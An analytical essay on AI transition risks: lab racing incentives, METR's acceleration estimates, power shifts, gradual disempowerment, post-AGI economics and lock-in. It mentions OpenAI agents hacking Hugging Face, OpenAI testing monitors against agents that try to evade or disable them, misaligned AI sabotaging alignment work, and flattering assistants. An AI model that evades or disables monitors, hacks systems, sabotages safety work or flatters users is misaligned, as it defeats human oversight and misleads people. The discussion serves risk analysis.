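Even if the extra work needed to make AI safe is manageable, it is dangerous if developers won't do it. The pressure to skip this work starts when several developers are so close together that a delay could make the leader fall behind.

Suppose two laboratories could each spend a month on extra checks. A laboratory that waits alone lowers its chance of winning the race by 10 percentage points and everyone's chance of catastrophe by 4 points. If its managers think a catastrophe would be twice as bad as winning would be good, waiting isn't worth it, because they give up 10 points and gain the equivalent of 8. If both laboratories waited, neither would lose ground, and the chance of catastrophe would fall by 8 points, which each would value as the equivalent of 16. Managers who share the same fears would therefore hurry, though they would all sign an enforceable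 agreement to wait.

Anthropic's recent behavior broadly fits this pattern. Version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company intends to manage the risks of its models, separates the measures Anthropic will take alone from those it would like every developer to be required to take. The second set describes what the whole industry would need to do to keep people safe, so thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concludes that anything less from Anthropic is presumably insufficient. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* relays the complaint that the company dropped earlier commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally. It also relays a defence from inside Anthropic that the company gave up significant business by refusing to sell to firms under Chinese control. Restraint does happen under competition, then, though refusing those sales did not require slower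 development.

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow the improvement of its models. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that METR was then measuring how much Anthropic had sped up. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, while President Trump and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia disagreed with it. Companies that want a collective slowdown but keep accelerating in the meantime are doing what the example predicts. Insincere companies would do the same, so it would take a binding agreement to tell whether these companies are sincere.

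Competition also makes checking harder. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish, whom KSL quotes, said that publishing the details "risks handing out a road map for others to go faster". That may be a good reason, but outsiders still can't verify the main conclusion. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) mentions that, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. That check could have provided some of the most direct evidence yet of how much one developer puts towards the safety tax.

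Some insiders think the companies' culture is a more basic problem than their incentives. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports until he resigned in 2026, said that the companies were not nearly careful enough and that rules and laws would fail without a change of culture. thezvi observes in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that Robinson isn't especially worried about existential risk. His evidence is therefore about everyday carelessness, which matters because the same staff, with the same habits, would have to handle more dangerous models.

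The race ends if a rule or a verified agreement binds everyone, if being first stops being worth much, or if one developer gets too far ahead to catch. The last outcome removes the need to hurry but leaves a single company with enormous power. However the race ends, its damage can outlast it. If a laboratory publishes a dangerous model for anyone to download, nobody can recall the copies, even under a later agreement. If the competition never stopped, it would count as a danger of the world after the transition.

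### Shifts in the balance of power

Rivalry between states becomes more dangerous when they expect AI to change who would win a war. In *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, Leicht describes two motives for attacking. A country that is falling behind may strike before its adversary's AI gets better. An aggressor may also see a last chance to attack a country that advanced AI will soon protect.

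The first motive can make war attractive even to a state that would prefer a lasting settlement. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 15. The declining state has an even chance of winning today, so it can expect to gain 35 from fighting now. In three years its rival will have better AI, and the declining state's chance will be 10%. The rival could then expect to gain 75 from fighting and would accept no less in a bargain, which leaves at most 25 for the declining state. The rival could promise today to be more generous later, but nobody could force it to keep the promise.

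The result depends on how much each side would lose by fighting. If each lost 50, as it easily might in a nuclear war, the declining state would gain nothing by attacking now and would do better to wait. Nuclear weapons therefore weaken the motive to attack early, unless states come to fear that AI will let a rival destroy their weapons or defend against them. Leicht cites Japan and Russia in 1904, Germany in 1914 and the Manhattan Project as cases in which fear of a rival's technological progress fuelled escalation. The Manhattan Project is the weakest example, because the United States built the bomb during a war that had already started.

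Power can shift inside a country too. Until now, seizing a state has required the cooperation of thousands of soldiers and officials, some of whom may refuse. AI that can do their work removes that protection. The danger is greatest while a small group has much better AI than the people who would have to stop it. Developers already have some advantage of this kind. The Indian Express lists three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October 2026, and Anthropic's staff were using unreleased models in their own research. Companies have ordinary reasons to test a model before selling it, so a gap of a few months isn't suspicious in itself. But if several years' worth of progress starts to happen in a few months, the same gap will give whoever controls the unreleased model a much larger advantage.

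Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, sees a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster will kill very large numbers of people or someone will overthrow the government. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls this timeline an outlier. Most people in the field who share these fears think such an event is more likely to be a few years away than a few months, but they take seriously the possibility that it could happen as soon as next year.

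This danger ends when the balance of power stops shifting, either because rivals have comparable AI and good defences or because nobody can challenge the leader any more. Inspections and credible agreements could end it sooner. Its effects become permanent if a war does irreparable damage, or if those who seize power can use AI to hold it indefinitely.

### Institutions that run out of time

Governments could reduce all of these dangers if they acted in time. The fourth mechanism starts when AI changes faster than legislatures and agencies can respond. If the pace of progress doubles, a law that takes two years to pass arrives after four years' worth of progress at the earlier rate. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* mentions economic models in which automated research compresses many years of progress into months, and at that speed even emergency legislation would come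 late. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes AI that designs its own successor as not inevitable, but says it could arrive before most institutions are prepared.

Leicht expects the worst moment to come after human-level AI is in wide use and before superintelligence exists. Politicians will then be willing to consider drastic measures, because voters will have seen what AI can do. But mass unemployment among office workers and tension between countries will make careful policy harder, and officials may not understand the technology well enough to write it. Warnings may not help, because there will be so many that the important ones are hard to pick out. Leicht's examples of serious mistakes include a hasty nationalisation that entrenches concentrated power, and botched rules for training the first superintelligent systems.

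Leicht therefore advises against drafting detailed laws for superintelligence now, when so little is known about it. It would be more useful to prepare for unemployment, spread access to AI more widely across countries and get more technical knowledge into government. This advice assumes a substantial period between human-level AI and superintelligence. Leicht expects one, probably lasting years, and accepts that the argument doesn't apply to a rapid intelligence explosion. METR's November estimate makes that assumption more doubtful.

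Outside oversight is still at an early stage. Mother Jones reports that requirements for independent audits are slowly emerging from state laws, agreements with the White House and negotiations in Congress. For now, evaluators get whatever access each company's policy allows. Anthropic has said it will give six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* found in November that much of the testing still takes place inside the companies. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that regulators have not yet settled what counts as AI-driven self-improvement.

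The shortage of time ends when AI development slows or when institutions get faster, perhaps by using AI themselves. But an irreversible choice could make the damage permanent, and failing to decide can be such a choice. If a government spends three years debating whether companies may publish the weights of a certain kind of model, and a company publishes them in the first year, the government has in effect permitted it.

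### The case for a gradual passage

All four mechanisms weaken if AI improves slowly enough for people to notice failures and correct them. One reason to expect this is doubt about how much AI progress has accelerated. Epoch AI examined four measures of capability and found no acceleration on one of them. The other three showed acceleration, but two straight lines fitted them best, one for older models and a steeper one for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. This looks more like a single change of pace than continuous acceleration, although several other curves fitted nearly as well on any individual measure.

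METR's estimate is also less certain than the headline figure suggests. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under different ways of analysing the data, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny summarises two possible explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The first would mean part of the apparent acceleration is an artefact. The scores also come from well-specified tasks, so they may be weak evidence of how models perform on messier work.

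In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (May 2026) thought it was too early to tell and suggested that a recent jump might reflect an increase in computing power that companies couldn't sustain. METR later found that training compute did not explain Anthropic's acceleration, which weakens this suggestion for that company. Todd also shows how totals can mislead. The combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026, but throughout this period OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. Much of the apparent acceleration came from Anthropic's growing share of the total.

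Bottlenecks may slow progress even if AI does some parts of research very quickly. In informal polls that The Indian Express describes, Anthropic staff with access to the strongest internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as without AI, but the measured pace of improvement only doubled. Either the staff were exaggerating or something else, such as computing power for experiments, was holding the research back. Thomas Kwa of METR, with whom some colleagues disagree, considered the case where work other than coding is a strict bottleneck on Anthropic's output of code. If that work originally took half of everyone's time, even instant coding could at most double the output. A commenter on Kwa's analysis wrote from experience that a team could test product ideas faster than before but found good ones about as often.

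METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. Its researchers changed their minds several times as they learned more and are not confident in the answer. Recent forecasts have also tended to underestimate the pace of progress. Thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

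A gradual transition would also give people smaller failures to learn from. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and METR later investigated the incident. Such warnings are useful only if developers change what they do before the next model arrives, and faster development leaves them less time to do so.

A slow transition to advanced AI isn't necessarily safe. It gives rival states more years to fear each other, and Leicht, who expects the transition to be slow, still considers it the most dangerous time in AI policy. The hopeful view depends both on progress being slow and on people using the time well.

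One kind of evidence that would favour it is a steady pace. A decade's worth of progress at the old rate will take five years if development stays at twice its earlier speed, but two and a half if the pace doubles again every year. Because METR looked for bottlenecks over the next 12 months, October 2027 is a natural date to check. An index still growing at about 1.9 times the old rate, or more slowly, would count against a runaway process, especially if other developers' models and measures of real work agreed.

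Better evidence about safety would matter just as much. It would be reassuring if outside evaluators, working without redactions, found the risk low for a model they believed capable of serious sabotage. Another low rating for models too weak to do harm would add little. Developers can prepare for such an evaluation by testing their safeguards against an opponent. Business Standard reports that OpenAI has tried its monitoring systems on recorded and simulated incidents in which advanced agents try to evade or disable them. If monitors kept catching those attempts as the agents improved, developers would have protection that did not depend on the models being weak.

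## Dangers that remain in a settled world

Some dangers would remain even if the monitors worked, the race ended without a disaster, and every AI system did what its operator wanted. Governments and companies that no longer need people might stop serving them, and the owners of the machines might receive nearly all income. Groups that care only about power might outgrow everyone else. Even a peaceful and prosperous world might be far worse than the one people could have built. The evidence for these dangers consists mostly of historical comparisons and simple models, because no society has yet managed without human labour.

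### When institutions stop needing people

Kulveit and colleagues call the slow loss of human influence *gradual disempowerment*. They argue that institutions serve people partly because they need people, an argument that applies differently to the economy, the state and culture.

Once AI did better work for less money, a firm that kept its human staff out of loyalty would have to charge more than its rivals and would lose customers. Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, expects human labour to become uncompetitive in almost every job, and doubts that a preference for human priests and poets will change this. Firms' need for human customers would fade more slowly. As AI systems came to manage companies, they would spend more on chips, power stations and one another's services, and human customers would have less influence on what the economy produces.

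Duvenaud, a computer scientist who once led an alignment-testing team at Anthropic, described the political side in an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin. In his account, liberal democracy spread because countries that educated their citizens and gave them power had better armies and more productive economies. A government that taxed AI companies and defended itself with AI would no longer need its citizens for revenue or defense. Duvenaud imagines 30 or 40% of the population with no job and plenty of time to protest, which would give the government a new reason to fear them. He thinks a state that tolerated these protests as it tolerates protest today would collapse, so any party in office would restrict them.

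Retired people are a partial counterexample. Most neither work nor fight, yet democracies spend heavily on them because they vote. However, workers also support pensions because they expect to grow old themselves. States that live on oil revenue may be a closer comparison. Many are autocracies, but Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that rights people have already established can survive a change in where their government gets its income, at least while most citizens still have jobs.

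Cultures have depended on people working and having children. A movement that persuaded its followers to stop doing either made them poorer or fewer, so it seldom lasted. Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, rejects much of the argument that people will gradually lose power to AI, but accepts that this restraint disappears when AI does the work. A society could then adopt ideas that harm its members without falling behind its neighbours. AI systems would also produce most of what people read and watch.

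Davidson replies that people will still choose what to consume, that those who fall for manipulative products will visibly do badly, and that others will copy the people who flourish. Davidson may underrate how far culture shapes what people want. Someone who grew up with AI companions that praised rule by AI might sincerely prefer it, and wouldn't look like a victim to others.

The three losses can make one another worse. Unemployed citizens have less money for newspapers and parties, weak parties let companies automate faster, and people in a culture that admires efficiency come to see human decisions as a defect. A sceptic could reply that if the economy, the state and culture all serve people reasonably well at the start, each could help to correct the others, as unions and voters did when they pushed for safer factories. But unions got much of their power from strikes, which are less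 effective when employers need fewer workers.

People can let AI make decisions without losing influence. Davidson points out that people are often selfish and incompetent, so aligned AI might govern better and give them more control over events. Patients who let a surgeon operate haven't lost control if they chose the operation and could have refused it. People would be disempowered if they could no longer choose what the AI's decisions were meant to achieve.

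### Advisers who could give a warning

Davidson's main reply is that if AI is aligned, people can ask it where events are leading. A few dozen people run the leading states and AI companies, and each of them could have a truthful, superintelligent assistant that would warn them if their current policies were going to lead them to lose power. Because the leaders are few and deal with one another repeatedly, they should be able to agree on a way out. Davidson guesses that a world in which everybody loses power despite solved alignment is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. He would also leave most work on the problem until later, since a slow process gives people time to study it with better AI.

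Duvenaud concedes that truthful, aligned advisers might be enough to prevent failures of coordination. But he asks why political leaders today so often appoint or listen to bad advisers. Even a superintelligent adviser may also be unsure where a policy will lead.

People who have been warned about a risk may still take it because of competition. For example, the managers of two rival companies might both have honest advice. The first company's managers tell their AI to make the company as powerful as possible within a week. The second company's managers give the same instruction but add that they must still be in charge at the end. If this condition slows the second company at all, the first company wins, and its managers may lose control even though they knew the risk.

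Managers who had to review every decision would slow their company down badly. But an AI that reliably acts for its owner can make every decision itself and pass on the profits, with almost no loss of speed. The owner would still need to be sure that the AI was reliable, and checking that thoroughly could be expensive, so competitors who were willing to skip the check would have an advantage.

It also matters whom an AI serves. A ministry's AI might be loyal to the ministry rather than the minister, who could end up approving decisions that nobody expected a human to question. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, but the king has no say in how the government spends it. However, Parliament's supporters executed Charles I and later drove out James II, so the monarchy's history illustrates a violent takeover at least as well as it illustrates an unnoticed loss of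 power.

Advice helps ordinary citizens less. An honest assistant can tell an unemployed person that the government is about to weaken the vote, but that person has no labour to withhold and little money to spend on resistance. Davidson's reply is strongest for people who already hold power. If the reply is right, the likely result is that only a small elite keeps control, which Davidson agrees is a real danger.

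Davidson also describes the most convincing case he can find against his own view. In this scenario, about 20 leading AI companies in several rival blocs compete, and their products are slightly misaligned but don't seek power. People get used to letting AI systems spend resources on the systems' own worthless projects. Flattering assistants outsell truthful ones, and people who object use AI less, so they own a shrinking part of the economy. Davidson doubts that such mild misalignment could last for years while millions of fast AI systems worked on alignment. The systems would either fix it or be misaligned enough to sabotage the work, which would bring back the more familiar danger of takeover.

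### Owning capital when labour earns nothing

Labour is the one productive asset that nearly everybody has. If it loses its value, income will depend almost entirely on who owns machines, land and companies. In a hypothetical economy, ten people earn equal wages, which together make up 60% of all income. The richest owns 70% of the capital, and the other nine share the rest equally. The richest receives 34% of all income, 4.6 times as much as each of the others. If the share from wages falls to zero, the richest receives 70%, or 21 times as much as each of the others.

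The other nine would still be better off than before if the economy had grown more than 2.2-fold, but their position relative to the owner would be hard to change. If everyone saved the same share of income and earned the same return, their relative wealth would never change. A person who started with nothing would have no wage to save from. Capital would also buy more, since a billionaire's newspaper or private army would no longer depend on recruits who might refuse or leave.

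Davidson responds to the gradual disempowerment argument by appealing to human ownership. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the human owners of capital, and AI can invest for them. If AI systems do earn wages, companies can make more of them so cheaply that competition may push their pay down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax whatever is left. He sees no competitive reason to let AI systems own property, because an owner can give an AI complete freedom to make money and still keep the proceeds.

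Duvenaud answers that competition limits companies' profits too, yet some earn more than they spend, reinvest the surplus and gain lasting advantages. AI systems might do the same if the law let them hold property. Existing owners may not capture the new wealth either. When Duvenaud made this point, most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. That barrier also excludes most AI systems, so by itself it is more a reason to expect a rich human minority than rule by machines.

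Duvenaud gives the example of the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Its members owned the land, had the political connections and knew many of the entrepreneurs, but most of the new wealth went to others. As he understands it, the aristocrats ended up slightly poorer in absolute terms while the country became much richer. Shares in the whole economy would have done better than farmland, so the example is partly an argument for holding a broad range of assets.

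Losing property would be more serious than it is now. Someone who loses their savings today can keep earning, but a pensioner who loses a pension may have nothing. People who live entirely on capital would all be in the pensioner's position, and they would depend on the state to respect their property even though it no longer needed their work.

In the Wiblin interview, Duvenaud expects the early years to look good, with cheap services and a long period of comfort. He expects trouble later, when the machine economy has doubled so often that land or energy runs short. Suppose a family spends 1% of its income on renting land, its income grows by 10% a year and rents grow by 30%. After about 28 years, the family's income could buy nearly 14 times as many ordinary goods, but rent takes all of it.

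A family that owned its land would avoid the rent but might face political pressure. Duvenaud imagines a government that finds it decadent for a few humans to use an acre when the same resources could run millions of virtual beings it considers more deserving.

The obvious remedy is to share the income. Paying ten dollars a day to eight billion people would cost about $29 trillion a year, around a quarter of current world output. In an economy a thousand times larger, the same payment would cost about 0.03% of output. A settled world could easily afford this and raise the payment as land and energy became more expensive.

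Payments also change what people compete for. When most people earn their own living, one person's success rarely harms another, but if everyone depends on a fixed public fund, each group gains by arguing that other ways of life deserve less. Duvenaud acknowledges that this argument is incomplete, since people could also unite to ask for a larger fund. Giving everyone shares instead of a payment that officials can cut each year would reduce the problem, but only while the state protected the shares.

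### States that compete at their citizens' expense

Competition with rivals might keep a state from treating its citizens well, even if it wanted to. The political scientist Morgan MacInnes presented work with Allan Dafoe on this danger at the July 2025 workshop that Duvenaud and colleagues convened. The machine-learning researcher Schaeffer (2025) recorded the argument in *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025*. A society's institutions affect both its people's wellbeing and its success against rivals, so competition selects among institutions. A technology that looks harmless can therefore make people worse off if it gives an advantage to institutions that neglect them.

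Schaeffer couldn't tell whether the talk was full of platitudes or clearly wrong. Its premises are close to platitudes, but its conclusion also requires competition so strong that a state can't spare even a small share of its output to look after its citizens. If that share were 0.1%, a rival would gain little by abandoning its own citizens.

Liam Patell of GovAI, a research organisation, replied to MacInnes. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute, he used evolutionary game theory to argue that competing states can reach an equilibrium that preserves welfare under certain conditions, such as when only two states compete.

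A standard repeated game, simpler than an evolutionary model, illustrates how two rivals might manage this. Each state gets a payoff of 10 a year while both treat their citizens well. A state that stops gets 15 for one year, because it can put the savings into weapons, but its rival then stops too and both get nothing in every later year. A state does better to keep treating its citizens well if it values a payoff next year more than a third as much as the same payoff this year.

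The equilibrium fails if one year's lead is enough to conquer the rival, because nobody would be left to retaliate. With 20 states, it would be harder to notice which had stopped, and retaliation would hurt the citizens of states that had done nothing wrong. In a second equilibrium, both states neglect their citizens because each expects the other to. Patell's result is a good argument against the view that competition must destroy welfare, but it doesn't show that two real states would reach the better equilibrium.

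It is also uncertain whether there would still be two. In *Conflict, Evolution, Hegemony, and the Power of the State*, Levine and Modica model societies that evolve through conflict, and find a tendency towards a single dominant state when outsiders have little influence. In their example, the dominant state sets inefficiently high taxes, pays its officials well and leaves its people with low welfare. Fanatical groups that pursue power regardless of the harm to themselves are the most likely to overthrow it. The model isn't about AI, but its condition that outsiders have little influence would hold under a world government, which would have no outsiders.

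### Whether good values can compete

Carlsmith asks more generally whether human values can compete, a question that also applies to a world without states. He accepts that human workers can't compete with advanced AI, but suggests that human values might. Parents who hire a guard to protect their children supply the purpose, while the guard supplies the labour. In the same way, highly competitive AI systems could earn money and fight wars for people, who would then spend the proceeds on what they care about.

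The safety tax described earlier could put such people at a disadvantage, and so could the goal itself. An AI that perfectly follows an owner who refuses to lie, steal or cause suffering has fewer options than an AI whose owner allows all three. Better alignment research can reduce the safety tax to zero, but the first AI would still have fewer options.

Some competition hurts everyone who takes part. Two countries may build huge arsenals although both would prefer small ones, and settlers may waste resources racing each other to new galaxies. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about these cases because every party gains from an agreement to stop and better technology may make agreements easier to enforce.

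Competitors who want only to grow are a harder problem. Carlsmith calls them "locusts", a word he later regretted. Suppose locusts and people start with equal resources and grow in proportion to what they reinvest. If the locusts reinvest everything, then by the time they have doubled 80 times, people who spend 1% of their surplus on what they enjoy will have 57% as much as the locusts, and people who spend 10% will have about 0.4% as much. For scale, humanity's energy use would have to double nearly 80 times to match the output of all the stars in the Milky Way.

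The people could avoid this loss by copying the locusts, reinvesting everything while expansion lasted and enjoying the results afterwards. This is Paul Christiano's *strategy-stealing assumption*, the idea that good values carry no inherent disadvantage because those who hold them can imitate any rival. Carlsmith objects that some strategies destroy what people are waiting to enjoy. Locusts might burn an entire galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. People who copied them would have nothing left to enjoy, and they couldn't reach an agreement with the locusts because the locusts don't regard the burning as a loss.

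Imitation could also fail in more ordinary ways. The most effective strategy might require tyranny or suffering. People might have to spend resources protecting fragile human bodies, or preventing their own values from changing, while their rivals did neither. Carlsmith also doubts that the success of liberal societies over the past century proves much, since a century offers only a small sample of the possible political systems.

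The strongest protection against locusts would be a world in which territory is much easier to defend than to take. Whoever arrived first could then live as they liked without losing what they held. Some of Carlsmith's acquaintances are confident that space warfare will favour the defender, but he isn't. Even if it does, this would not help with territory that the locusts reached first.

Otherwise someone has to stop locusts from arising or growing powerful. That could mean bans on creating such agents, or limits on reproduction, space settlement and weapons. Carlsmith compares this to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children so that they couldn't overthrow him. The enforcers might become tyrants, or might stop a culture from changing while it still had much to learn. One member of his audience suggested tolerating every set of values except the locusts'. Carlsmith agreed that a narrow ban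 would be easier to accept, but another questioner pointed out that the first such agents would probably be only partly locust-like, so a rule would have to specify how locust-like an agent could be.

A world of locusts might be less bleak than it sounds. The locusts would need to be intelligent enough to build spaceships and outwit rivals, and if such intelligence brings consciousness, their world would contain plenty of it. Millidge, in *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, describes the fear that AI systems will copy themselves so quickly that competition removes the values people gave them. But many human values also appear in other animals, which evolved under fierce competition, so some of these values may be useful enough to survive. Carlsmith takes these possibilities seriously but still thinks unlimited competition could be so bad that people shouldn't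 risk it.

### A safe world that falls far short

A world could avoid all of these dangers and still waste most of its opportunities. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse make this argument in *Better Futures* (2025), a series of essays that includes the proposals on space governance described earlier. They separate the chance that humanity survives from the value of the future if it does. Expected value is the product of the two:

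expected value = chance of survival × share of achievable value, given survival

Suppose the chance of survival is 80% and a surviving civilisation achieves on average 10% of the value it could have had. Expected value is then 8% of the maximum. Removing every threat to survival would raise it to 10%, while making the surviving world as good as possible would raise it to 80%, a gain 36 times as large.

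Even a world that most people today would call a utopia could achieve only a small share of the value that was possible, because one serious moral mistake might cancel much of the good. A free and wealthy society might mistreat conscious digital minds that outnumbered humans a million to one. It might also leave most of space unused, or fill it with lives that are barely good. If a society's value is the product of five factors, and it gets 70% on each, it achieves only 17% of what was possible.

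This arithmetic relies on the assumption that a vastly larger civilisation could be vastly more valuable. Someone who thinks a few billion happy and secure lives are already nearly as good as any future could be will put the share much higher. The numbers therefore depend on a moral view as well as a forecast, and nobody can measure them.

MacAskill and Moorhouse take seriously two reasons for optimism, reflection and trade, but don't think they make a near-ideal future likely. People with abundant time and wise AI advisers might discover their mistakes, but they may not want to reflect on their values, or may reflect and reach different conclusions. Those who still disagree could trade. If one group cares about life on Earth and another about distant galaxies, each can have most of what it wants. But trade works badly if a few people hold all the power, and some groups could extract concessions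 by threatening to create whatever others find terrible.

This danger can arise without anyone losing influence, unlike gradual disempowerment. A democracy in which every citizen had an equal say could vote for a mediocre future, and its citizens might be content with it.

### The search for a good equilibrium

The workshops on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria are meant to find a world that would be both good for people and stable. After the first one, in July 2025, the Schwartz Reisman Institute reported Duvenaud's view that nobody had yet proposed "any especially plausible trajectory in which human interests are respected post-AGI". He thought the best available plan was roughly to ask AI what to do and hope that property rights held. He told Wiblin he saw a 70 to 80% chance of losing much of what humanity values by 2100.

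The participants proposed parts of a solution. Jacob Steinhardt, who runs the AI research organisation Transluce, suggested publishing large collections of examples in which AI acts on good values, so that later models would learn from them. Aviv Ovadya proposed AI delegates that could represent citizens in large negotiations. Richard Ngo thought very unequal beings might live together as parents and children do. Most of the talks lasted less than ten minutes, and the proposals were closer to starting points for research than to plans.

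The second workshop took place in San Diego in December 2025. Its programme, announced in *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Economics, Culture, and Governance*, included the economist Anton Korinek on the economics of AI and Millidge on whether competition leads to values that humans would recognise. Korinek urged people to think about relative prices instead of assuming that everything will become cheap, a point illustrated by the example of the family whose rent rises. The organisers still heard no good answer when they asked how the world could be pleasant for humans after AGI, but they thought participants were starting to agree on useful ways to approach the question.

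*Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria* described the third workshop, scheduled for 23 and 24 May 2026 in Berkeley. It raised the question of whether any equilibrium would preserve human values that bring no competitive advantage. The announced speakers included Christiano on "a typical, reasonably-good future" and Leicht on "the permanent periphery".

The lack of a convincing plan is weaker evidence of doom than it may seem. Nobody in 1800 could have described how industrial countries would get pensions, public schools and votes for women. But the people who won those things had leverage because others needed their labour, and future reformers may not have that leverage.

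### Dangers that begin during the transition

Gradual disempowerment begins as soon as AI replaces workers, advisers and writers on a large scale, long before the world is settled. The best time to resist it is in these early stages. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for an upheaval that people cause because they expect advanced AI, whether or not it has arrived. Just as depositors can ruin a sound bank by withdrawing their money because they believe it will fail, voters or workers who believe that AI will make them powerless may act while they still have power. Their reaction could lead to good laws or violent conflict.

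The transition also shapes who owns what. Families can buy shares while they still have wages, and governments can acquire public stakes in AI companies before those companies are powerful enough to refuse. Land and energy become dangerously scarce only later, when the people who most need to own something may have no means of buying it.

States may start to neglect their citizens as early as the transition, if AI takes over policing and war before peace between the leading powers is secure. The contest with locusts is mostly a danger of the settled world, although companies and armies already have reasons to favour AI that is good at gathering resources. A mediocre future also does most of its damage later, but some of its causes, such as the first laws on digital minds, could arise during the transition.

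The slow dangers can also make the fast ones worse. Duvenaud thinks the most likely future is one in which people lose some of their power and then either fail at alignment or suffer a much faster takeover. After years of losing influence, they would be less able to respond, and the settled world would begin under the control of AI.

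## How events in the transition fix the later world

The transition to advanced AI and the world that follows have different dangers, but events during the transition can determine what the later world is like. Most events in history have not had such lasting influence. A war or an election shapes a few decades, until later ones override its effects. Advanced AI might change this by making *lock-in* possible, where institutions, values or a distribution of power become fixed and persist for a very long time.

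For years the idea had little detailed support. Holden Karnofsky, who argued that this could be the most important century in history, conceded in *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021) that his treatment of lock-in was "pretty hand-wavy". The most thorough argument is now Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), which Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman wrote in 2022. They call a feature of the world locked in once uncertainty about its long-run future has dropped sharply. Unlike Ord's definition, which requires change to be almost impossible, theirs is meant to include a dictator who could resign on any day but never will.

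### How an institution could last for millions of years

Finnveden and colleagues claim that AGI would let people build an institution that pursues almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. By AGI they mean AI that does every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person, so their claim doesn't require superintelligence. They also assume that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up the institution and give it the means to defend itself. They discuss only briefly whether anyone would build one.

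An institution can't follow a goal for long if nobody remembers exactly what the goal was, and written records don't preserve enough of it. The Bible has influenced billions of people, but nobody can ask its writers about technologies they never imagined. An AI system could store a goal as a mind that answers questions. If the founders wanted all major decisions to be democratic, they could spend years discussing hard cases with the system, such as whether a digital person who makes a copy of herself gets a second vote. When a new case came up centuries later, the institution could restart the original system and ask it.

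Extra copies protect the stored mind from damage. Suppose each copy of a bit has a 1% chance of being corrupted each year, independently of the others, and a yearly check resets every copy to match the majority. The majority will be wrong at about one check in 3,400 with three copies, and about one in 80 million with nine. Each further pair of copies cuts the error rate more than twentyfold, so a few dozen copies would protect even a mind stored as trillions of bits for a million years. The calculation fails if one event damages many copies together, as a meteor would if they were all in the same building. The institution would therefore keep them in many parts of the world.

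Perfect copying doesn't stop a goal from changing through experience. An AI system that runs a police force has to learn about new crimes and new technology. Human values seem to be mixed up with everything else a person knows, and if AI is similar, learning could shift its goals. Finnveden and colleagues suggest several precautions:

- The institution often resets its systems to an earlier state that it has tested thoroughly.
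- Systems that need long experience work under supervisors that have less of it.
- Before a major decision, the institution starts several fresh copies of the original mind, briefs each one differently and follows the majority.
- If some argument reliably changes the copies' values, the institution keeps its systems away from it, and in the extreme case stops all progress in philosophy.

They think it is more likely than not that such methods could practically eliminate any internal drift the institution wanted to avoid. They also warn that treating minds this way could be a moral catastrophe if AI systems matter morally, though an unscrupulous ruler might not care.

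The founders would first have to align their AI, but this would be easier for them than for a laboratory in a race. They would need only human-level systems, and a dominant institution could ban more capable systems that it didn't trust, so it could test for as long as it liked. If nobody solved alignment, the likely alternative would be rule by misaligned AI, which might also be permanent.

Past rulers struggled most with enforcement. Many regimes have fallen to foreign armies or to their own soldiers. A world government would have no foreign enemies. If loyal AI ran its army, power stations and courts, nobody could bring it down by refusing to work.

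Watching everyone would be expensive at first. Finnveden and colleagues estimate that renting computing power similar to a human brain's cost about $10 an hour in 2022. At that price, an AI watcher for each of eight billion people would have cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly six times current world output. The price of computing has historically fallen at least sixfold a decade, and three decades at that rate would reduce the annual cost to about $3 trillion. A regime would probably need much less surveillance than this, because it would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, assembling a rival power or escaping into space.

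A regime that nobody can overthrow could still be a democracy in which citizens vote on everything except whether to keep voting. Some lock-in may even be necessary to protect what people value, since a democracy without it might eventually abolish itself.

Natural disasters are a smaller threat than they might seem. Ord estimates the existential risk from nature at about 1 in 10,000 per century, which would give humanity a 37% chance of lasting a million years. An AI civilisation should do much better, because it wouldn't catch human diseases and could run on nuclear power while dust from an asteroid impact or a volcanic eruption blocked the sun. Over billions of years, the institution would have to leave Earth and might meet an alien civilisation as strong as itself.

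Finnveden and colleagues are most confident about a civilisation that stays on Earth for millions of years, because it could survive by refusing to change at all. Leaving aside aliens, they think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years. Their argument is weakest on alignment and drift, where they know of no decisive objection but can't rule out every way an AI's goals might change.

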